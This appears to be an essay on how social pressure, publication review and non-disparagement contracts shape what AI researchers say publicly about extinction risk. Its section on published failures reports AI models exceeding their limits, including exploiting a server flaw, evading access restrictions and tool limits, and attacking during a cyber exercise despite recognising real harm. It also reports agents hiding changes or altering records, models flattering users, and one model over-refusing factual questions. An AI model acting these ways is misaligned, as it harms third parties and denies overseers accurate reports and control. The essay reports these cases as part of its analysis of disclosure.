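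Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill that Soares described as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares had advised the drafters to name the danger of extinction openly. He thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industry regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations. He also recalled saying at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate.

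A critic in the comments replied that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that officials had been receptive since he began meeting their staff in 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had done much of the persuading. The friend cautioned that even if bluntness worked in 2025, that does not show it would have worked in 2023.

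Buck Shlegeris agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener may feel insulted and withhold their real objection.

Another commenter, who thought the risk was closer to 25% than 90%, said they could not honestly tell officials that AI development "should stop" without saying how. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime should stop, when what mattered was what would replace it. Soares thought that people who argue about 25% versus 90% forget that they agree the race to superintelligence is reckless, and then offer officials only their uncertainty.

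Raising alarm can also backfire, because some people have learned to ignore anyone who tells them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. One commenter thought many critics of AI safety understood the argument for it this way. Soares agreed that people who consider the danger substantial should stop arguing from a tiny chance.

Tact may also have helped campaigners, who often quote the heads of AI companies on the danger of AI. In the replies to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one critic argued that campaigners could do so only because people worried about AI had worked with those companies. If less worried firms had led the field, their chiefs might have dismissed the danger as science fiction. But the insiders also helped to build the systems they were warning about, so their involvement may have done serious harm.

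### What researchers said in surveys and what they signed

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of the people they contacted. More recent expert panels include *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The table lists them alongside three public statements, the latest being *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

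| Source and date | Who took part | How it appeared | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers, executives and others | With names | Whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | They agreed |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | As group figures | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
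| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Researchers, public figures and members of the public | With names | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | They called for it |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 experts | As group figures | Chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks within five years | Above 10% for 18 of them |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | As group figures | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 10% if AI advances rapidly, 2% if slowly |
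| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies | With names | Tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | They asked the US government to support them |

The 2025 panel's figures look alarming partly because $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The 2026 panel used a much higher threshold, though it was still far short of extinction.

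Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median and mean in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

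Leahy and Alfour's "more than a 10% chance we all die" was therefore not a fringe estimate in 2023, though a median of 5% doesn't show that most researchers privately expected disaster.

These figures are now more than three years old. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer ones in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts. That month, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This shows that many researchers wanted a change of policy, but not how likely they thought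 extinction was.

Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which a change of wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their average was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias, but nobody can be sure how the roughly 85% who did not respond would have answered.

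### Why a survey cannot measure public silence

Even a perfect anonymous survey would record only private opinions. Finding out whether people speak differently in public requires comparing how the same people, or similar ones, answer the same question in both settings. Most AI researchers have never had to give a public probability of extinction, so a computer vision specialist who privately thinks it is 5% isn't hiding that view if no journalist has ever asked about it.

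Public disagreement may also be sincere. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. They may dismiss the danger because they have not heard the arguments, or because they found them weak. On Kuran's theory, though, some may not have heard the arguments because other people kept quiet, so sincere disagreement does not rule out earlier concealment.

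Social scientists use list experiments to uncover preference falsification. A random half of the participants might see four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of participants would hold the extra belief. If only 25% of a similar random group endorsed it when their names would be published, the gap of 15 percentage points would be an estimate of how many people conceal the belief in public.

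### Signing at the same time

Signed statements can make private opinion easier to express, but they don't measure it. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence urging the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

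The organisers collected signatures before publication, so nobody had to speak first. In the example of the ten researchers, someone who needs to hear nine others before speaking could sign on the same day as Ann. The sentence was also short and contained no probability, reasons or policy, which left little to attack. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it honestly. This made it easy for people to admit that they were worried, but readers learned little about how worried they were or what they wanted done.

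The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the initial signatories. They may have disagreed with the policy or been unwilling to support it alone while their rivals carried on, and we can't tell which from a list of signatures.

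Employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but asked only for the means to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, everyone knows that everyone holds it, and so on. Researchers can learn from an anonymous survey how many of their colleagues are worried, but from a list of names they can also learn which ones are, and that those colleagues are willing to say so publicly.

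Signing a statement together can make researchers seem more worried about extinction than they are. Once most of a team has signed, a colleague who disagrees may sign to avoid looking indifferent to human survival. Readers don't know how many people the organisers invited or why some refused, so they can't compare the number of signatures with a percentage from a survey.

### The resignation of September 2026

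On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers phrase their concerns to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the public replies of current and former employees of leading AI companies.

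Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda, who was still at DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Within a week, several company heads had called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

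This looks like one of Kuran's cascades, and Coxon's remark about the press is direct testimony that some insiders had softened their views in public. Contracts may also have restricted what some of them could say about an employer. But not everyone who spoke out was revealing a hidden belief. Christiano said that he *now* saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He had given frightening probabilities in public by 2023, so he seems to have changed his estimate of how soon disaster might come.

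Zeteo also selected people who were raising the alarm, so the list can't show how many of their colleagues disagreed. Even on the list, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability he put on literal extinction. Kuran warned that after a cascade, people who never held the once-hidden opinion have a reason to claim they always did. What researchers wrote or told colleagues before 8 September is therefore better evidence of concealment than what they remembered afterwards.

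### Job talks and academic caution

University researchers have to impress hiring committees, which may discourage them from discussing extinction risk. In 2021, the academic who had struggled to join the Alignment Forum wrote that most AI researchers still considered the long-term AI safety community's beliefs fringe. The academic said that candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks because they knew it would lose them an offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. This is one person's account of other people's motives, though from someone close to the job market.

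Academic caution also has an older cause. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher traces it to the "AI winters", periods when researchers had a bad reputation for promising too much. Researchers learned to value rigorous results over predictions. Someone who accepts that standard may leave extinction out of a talk because they think it too speculative, rather than because they fear for their job.

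In November 2026, the same researcher found academics still "a bit more cautious" about the future, but thought that AI could already do so much that people hardly needed to speculate. Some colleagues said, when asked, that AI would surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough. They apparently did not bring up this startling belief unprompted, and they seemed to live as before.

The 2021 claim has probably become too broad. Silva's count showed that safety papers have become much more common at AI conferences, so a candidate can now present safety research as ordinary technical work. Forecasting human extinction in a job talk may still be risky, but neither account includes the hiring figures needed to confirm this. If candidates do still avoid the subject, this affects their research as well as their talks, because a candidate has to spend years building a record in whatever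 the talk is about.

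## What companies let their safety researchers publish

Researchers at AI companies also have to build a record of work, but their employers decide how much of it outsiders can read. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have some form of publication review, which determines whether and when researchers may publish a finding. Reviewers may hold a paper back to prevent misuse, protect a trade secret or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders usually don't learn that a withheld paper exists.

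### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it would withhold this version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a technical paper and a smaller version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one in November.

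OpenAI used the nine months to let outside partners study the risks, including how convincing people found the text and how extremists might adapt the model. It also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's writing, but thought the detector too unreliable to use alone.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. The delay also didn't keep such a model from the public. In August 2019, Brown University graduate students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own full-size copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but decided against it after discussing the risks with others.

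In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the model was harmless or that the delay had worked. It seems more likely that the model was harmless, since anyone could have used the students' copy during the last few months of the delay. OpenAI had at least told the public what it was withholding and why, so critics could dispute its reasons. They could not do this with most of MIRI's undisclosed research, because they did not know what it was.

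### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, whose *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out a general procedure for handling dangerous findings. The policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, such as code that trains models faster. It explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation. Conjecture also wanted to hide its interest in some techniques that other people had already published, because that interest might draw attention to them.

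Conjecture argued that it should keep some secrets from its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know them. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is about 74%. The company therefore sorted its projects into three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to relax the level |
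|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project, plus the company's "infohazard coordinator" |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | Everyone on the project, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, as the information is already out |

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project.

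Suppose an employee named Maya is working on a public interpretability project, studying the internal workings of a model. She finds the components that a small language model uses to recognise repeated patterns. She also notices that they form much sooner if the model sees its training examples in a certain order. This might help safety researchers notice when a model is about to acquire a dangerous skill, but it might also help any company train models faster.

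Maya takes the finding to her project leader or to Leahy. Conjecture advised staff who were unsure whether an idea was risky to assume that it was, and to start a separate secret project to find out. Leahy accepts requests for secret projects by default and has to justify a refusal. He, Maya and the project leader go on the access list. They move their notes to a restricted folder and, where possible, discuss the finding aloud instead of writing about it. Maya may tell colleagues that she has a secret project, but nothing more.

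At a meetup, a researcher from another organisation describes an idea very similar to Maya's. Maya can listen but can't share her own results, even if the two may never meet again. To add this person to the list, she has to consult the project leader and give every member a chance to object. Leahy settles any objection and can veto someone whom all the members want.

Months later, the team decides that its method for finding the components is safe to share without the training trick. If everyone on the list agrees in writing, they can discuss the method with a wider group while keeping the trick secret. To publish the method, they would also need the trusted outsiders' approval. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this role.

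This procedure could make Maya more candid with a few colleagues. She can discuss her idea in confidence without first proving that it's dangerous, so she has less reason to suppress it, as Soares said many people at MIRI had done with theirs. Conjecture also wanted employees to lose "zero social capital" by keeping a secret.

However, it is much easier to make a project secret than to release it. One reader pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to relax the restrictions on it, because all of them must agree. If each member has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, a team of three will agree 73% of the time, but a team of ten only 35%. Another reader, from Lightcone Infrastructure, thought that waiting for outsiders could stretch a decision from days to months, and suggested deadlines, such as giving the coordinator two days to answer a request to add a collaborator.

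The same reader worried that Leahy would have nobody to talk to about the company's whole strategy, because no one else knew all its secrets, and recommended that a second person know them too. That person could also help catch mistakes, since otherwise only Leahy would be in a position to notice if two secret teams relied on the same faulty assumption. The preference for speech over writing makes mistakes even harder to catch, because a colleague who joins later has few notes to check.

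Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy takes an emotional toll, especially on employees who socialise mainly with each other and mostly talk about work. It considered giving people at least one project they could discuss, and two colleagues volunteered as confidants. But it thought it should generally avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets, which gives employees who find secrecy hard a reason to hide it.

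One reader asked for an account of how Conjecture's policy had worked after six months, and noted that secrecy might make this difficult. Another complained that Conjecture had described a process without explaining how to decide whether an idea is dangerous, which would leave Maya's project leader and Leahy to guess.

### Who gains from a published finding

Bostrom considered a larger version of Maya's problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but that its long-term effects were harder to judge. If companies share their code and scientific results, their rivals can catch up, and the leader may no longer have time for safety measures that slow it down. For example, a company with a one-year lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but not if openness has cut its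 lead to three months.

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques more clearly beneficial, because rivals that copy them become safer. Maya's finding is harder to classify, because a rival could use the same paper to monitor a model or to train a more powerful one.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe looked more closely at misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders, and identified several things that affect the answer:

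- whether attackers already have the knowledge or would soon discover it themselves
- how well attackers and defenders can understand and apply it
- how much effort will go into finding a defence
- whether an effective defence exists
- how difficult it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it

AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours the defenders because a software company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that publishing may not favour defenders in AI research. For example, if someone publishes a better way to generate convincing lies, no company can send out an update that stops people believing them.

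A weakness in one company's model is more like a software flaw, because the company can often repair or replace the model after a private warning. Maya's training trick can't be patched once competitors know it, so the main question is how soon they would have found it on their own.

In 2023, interpretability researchers argued about whether to publish their work. Soares still supported interpretability research, but thought researchers should keep their work private if they began to understand AI well enough to make it significantly more capable. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no single rule would suit the whole field. They recommended that researchers publish their work widely unless it had a high potential to increase AI capabilities, in which case they should first share it with a few trusted people and organisations.

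Interpretability research has contributed to capabilities research in at least one case. Researchers at Anthropic had identified "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In late 2022, the Stanford team behind H3, a new design for language models, used a small test based on this ability to find out what earlier designs lacked. H3 did not displace the dominant design.

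Publishing also helps researchers catch mistakes, because they can easily believe a plausible but wrong explanation of what part of a model does. Another team can test the explanation on a different model, but only if they know about it. A trusted circle can do some of this testing, but its members may share the original team's blind spots. This seems a good reason to publish most results, since they only slightly help anyone train a model. Maya's trick might be an exception, because her finding suggests how to use it.

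### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, in order to protect its lead in AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the claim to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Danger to the public was apparently not the main concern in the review process they described.

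By 2025, DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers about generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google published the transformer, the design that most language models now use, in 2017.

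A company has an ordinary commercial reason to delay a paper like that. Withholding evidence about weaknesses is harder to defend. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had feared the work on OpenAI would look like retaliation. If so, reviewers were protecting a rival's reputation to avoid a quarrel, and users of both companies' products lost information.

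DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that it did not block papers about security flaws, and routinely published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws. Both accounts could be accurate if DeepMind usually published such papers but made exceptions. There is no public list of submitted papers to check this against.

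In *Career Update*, Nicholas Carlini (2025), who studies how attackers can defeat machine-learning systems, explained why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years at Google. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers without the gloss of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder over several years.

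Carlini warned readers not to judge the company by his publications. He had published many papers, but only because he was willing to force his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". Doing the same would probably be much riskier for a junior researcher who needs a good reference.

Carlini gave few details because he saw no compelling public interest in describing his internal complaints. He did not name a blocked paper or describe the reviewers' arguments, so readers can't judge whether any particular decision was reasonable. Still, his account supports the main claim of the newspaper's anonymous sources, and he published it about a month before the newspaper's story appeared.

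DeepMind was also slow to release some information it had promised. Google had pledged at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust. The delay does not show that anyone suppressed a finding, since the staff may simply have been late with the paperwork. However, people were already using the model when the card came out, which made the card less useful as a warning.

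### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 partly because its limits on publishing had "become too much". He said that so many people now reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. But he thought some restrictions were reasonable in industry, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy.

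Even people outside the review process could feel pressure. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was angry with Helen Toner, then a board member, over a research paper that implicitly criticised the company. If a board member can get into trouble for this, an employee may well choose a less contentious topic before any reviewer sees a draft.

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four sources told the magazine that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and later joined METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company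 of Silencing Research*.

The team's place in the company made his concern plausible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, answered to Chris Lehane, the global affairs executive, who had a reputation for managing political crises. Under Chatterji, the team published an estimate that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The estimate could be accurate and still mislead readers about AI's overall effect if the company does not publish comparable work on lost jobs.

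OpenAI had earlier published research with less comforting findings. In 2023, its researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their work tasks affected by language models. This helps show what the critics thought had changed, though one paper can't establish a trend.

Shortly after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent staff a memo, which Futurism also describes. Kwon argued that OpenAI should not avoid difficult subjects but should also build solutions, because it was releasing the technology and people would expect it to take responsibility for the results. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the economists did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

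Kwon's argument is a good reason to do more than publish, but a weaker reason to publish less, because governments and schools also have to prepare for lost jobs and can't use a study that only OpenAI has read. A company that waits to publish until it has a solution will also take longest to disclose the problems it finds hardest to solve.

### Failures that companies did publish

Some companies have published findings that make their own models look bad. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

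- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It said this was to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because the organisations had asked for it. As in Conjecture's scheme, people who could fix the problem learned more than the public did.

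Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". The report does not name the organisations, so readers can't ask them whether they agree.

Outsiders can check a company's interpretation more easily if it releases the underlying records. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It also argued that the misbehaviour was narrow in scope, partly because the models never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. Readers can check this claim against the transcript, at least for that incident.

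Anthropic has also published case studies of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. It said it wanted to give other developers concrete failures to measure and guard against. The company also has commercial reasons to publish such work, because it sells itself as careful and can later report that a new model does better on the same tests. Those reasons may make it more likely to publish the findings, and they do not make the findings false. But a company can gain a reputation for candour by discussing some failures while keeping quiet about others.

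In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had designed and run on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks or making drugs. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most of the tests. Almost all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

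OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, so it made fewer false statements but also gave fewer useful answers. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted some attempts to get around their safeguards better than Claude did.

In this exchange, a company whose model did badly did not decide alone whether to publish the result. Both companies had agreed to the exchange beforehand, so a critical finding looked less like an attack on a competitor, which had reportedly been DeepMind's worry. However, each company still chose its own tests, and both knew that treating a rival harshly might end the cooperation. The models were already on sale, so the exchange could not stop a flawed release.

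### Why publications cannot show what is missing

Suppose a company's researchers test ten safeguards and find that five work and five fail. The company's reviewers approve all five papers about successes for publication, but only one about a failure. Outsiders then read six accurate papers and see an 83% success rate, when the true rate was 50%. The one published failure may reassure them, because it suggests the company is willing to release bad news.

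A company whose researchers had tested only those six safeguards would have published the same papers, so reading them more carefully would not help anyone tell the two companies apart. Readers would need to know how many studies the researchers began and what happened to the unpublished ones.

Delays are also hard to see, because a paper that comes out in October may have been finished in April or just the week before. If it describes a flaw in a model that the company has since replaced, reviewers can truthfully say they published it, even though many of the people who could have benefited from the warning have stopped using the model.

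Leaked complaints from seven scientists can show that a company restricts safety papers, but not how often, because researchers with a grievance are more likely to contact a journalist than those whose papers were approved easily. A company's list of published safety papers has the opposite bias, because it omits the papers the company blocked.

Each year, a company could publish how many papers its researchers submitted for internal review, how many it approved, delayed and refused, and why. This would not reveal a dangerous method or a trade secret. Someone independent would need to check that reviewers did not label embarrassing results as hazardous. Even accurate totals would omit papers researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal.

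### Whether review changed what researchers studied

The clearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about where researchers choose to work. Carlini moved to Anthropic to continue his security research. He had considered a university post and a new nonprofit, but wanted to influence advanced models before their release. After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, he believed the company was willing to publish safety findings but kept its techniques for training its best models private. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others could get the same assurances.

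Cunningham also left instead of changing subject, and Brundage had wanted the freedom to write about more topics. People with good alternatives can leave, but those who need their salary or visa may drop a project quietly, and nobody has a reason to write about them. The known cases therefore probably make researchers look more determined to keep their topics than they usually are.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports broader figures from the data company Zeki. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left; in the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23, it made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki thought stricter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who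 cared about research.

The timing fits this explanation, but several others fit too. Current and former staff told Nolan about higher pay elsewhere, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Many of them evidently stayed in industry rather than leaving it for complete freedom to publish.

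DeepMind organised more of its work around its Gemini models, and staff said this displaced some of the open-ended science that had attracted them. Over about a year, it reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Some moved to Gemini and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. These changes are not evidence that DeepMind's publication review caused the shift, because managers can redirect a team without such a review.

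To separate the two, someone would need to compare the projects researchers proposed before and after the rules became stricter, including abandoned ones, with proposals at a company whose rules stayed the same. DeepMind has its own staff's proposals but has not published such a comparison.

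## Contracts that forbid criticism of an AI company

A researcher whose paper fails publication review can still resign and describe the problem in their own words, unless a contract forbids it. A non-disparagement clause bars even criticism that reveals no secret. OpenAI put such a clause in its exit agreements until May 2024, and in autumn 2026 many of Google DeepMind's British staff found they had agreed to one for life.

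### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave the holder a share of its future profits. Employees gradually earned the right to keep these units, and those they had already earned, known as vested equity, could be worth millions of dollars. Most people would assume that vested equity was theirs for good.

OpenAI required departing employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. An ordinary general release is a promise not to sue an employer over past events, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disclosure agreement and a lifelong ban on criticising the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it.

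In two cases that Piper examined, a departing employee had seven days to find a lawyer, understand a long contract and decide whether to risk the money before the papers expired. The threat may have been legally weak, since OpenAI's earlier terms mentioned only a general release, and a ban on criticism is not a normal part of one. But an employee could be certain of that only by refusing to sign and perhaps going to court.

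Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, later said he had signed only to keep his equity.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". The threat could still have done harm even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a company has no reason to punish people who sign and keep quiet.

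Within days, Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on Altman's account. According to Gizmodo, Altman and other executives had signed papers that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. In a message to staff, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox, Kwon admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and said the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

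Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so the signatures show only that Altman could have known. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had reasons to dislike the company, but also a strong reason not to lie to a court.

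On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Outsiders don't know how many of these agreements remained.

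### Why a secret clause affects people who never signed

Suppose an outsider tries to judge whether a company takes safety seriously from what its former researchers say. At first, the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that any one of them has serious concerns. A researcher who has serious concerns and is free to speak will voice them 80% of the time, and one without serious concerns has nothing to criticise.

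If nobody has signed anything, silence is reassuring. When half of former researchers have serious concerns and 80% of those speak up, the chance that a silent researcher has serious concerns is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. Now suppose that half of them, worried or not, have secretly promised not to criticise the company. A worried researcher then speaks up only 40% of the time, and the chance that a silent researcher is worried rises to 37.5%. Because the reader can't tell who signed, the silence of a contented researcher who signed nothing also loses most of its value as evidence.

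Secret clauses also make praise less credible. When a former employee writes that the company's testers are excellent, readers would normally expect her to say so if managers ignored the testers' findings. Under a secret clause, she might have left that out because her contract required it. Readers will be just as suspicious of praise from a colleague who never signed and sincerely admires the company.

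Former employees who are free to criticise an AI company can say so, as Cullen O'Keefe did after leaving OpenAI. If they all did, readers could guess that those who said nothing had signed a contract forbidding criticism. But someone who said nothing only because they rarely post online would then seem to have signed one too.

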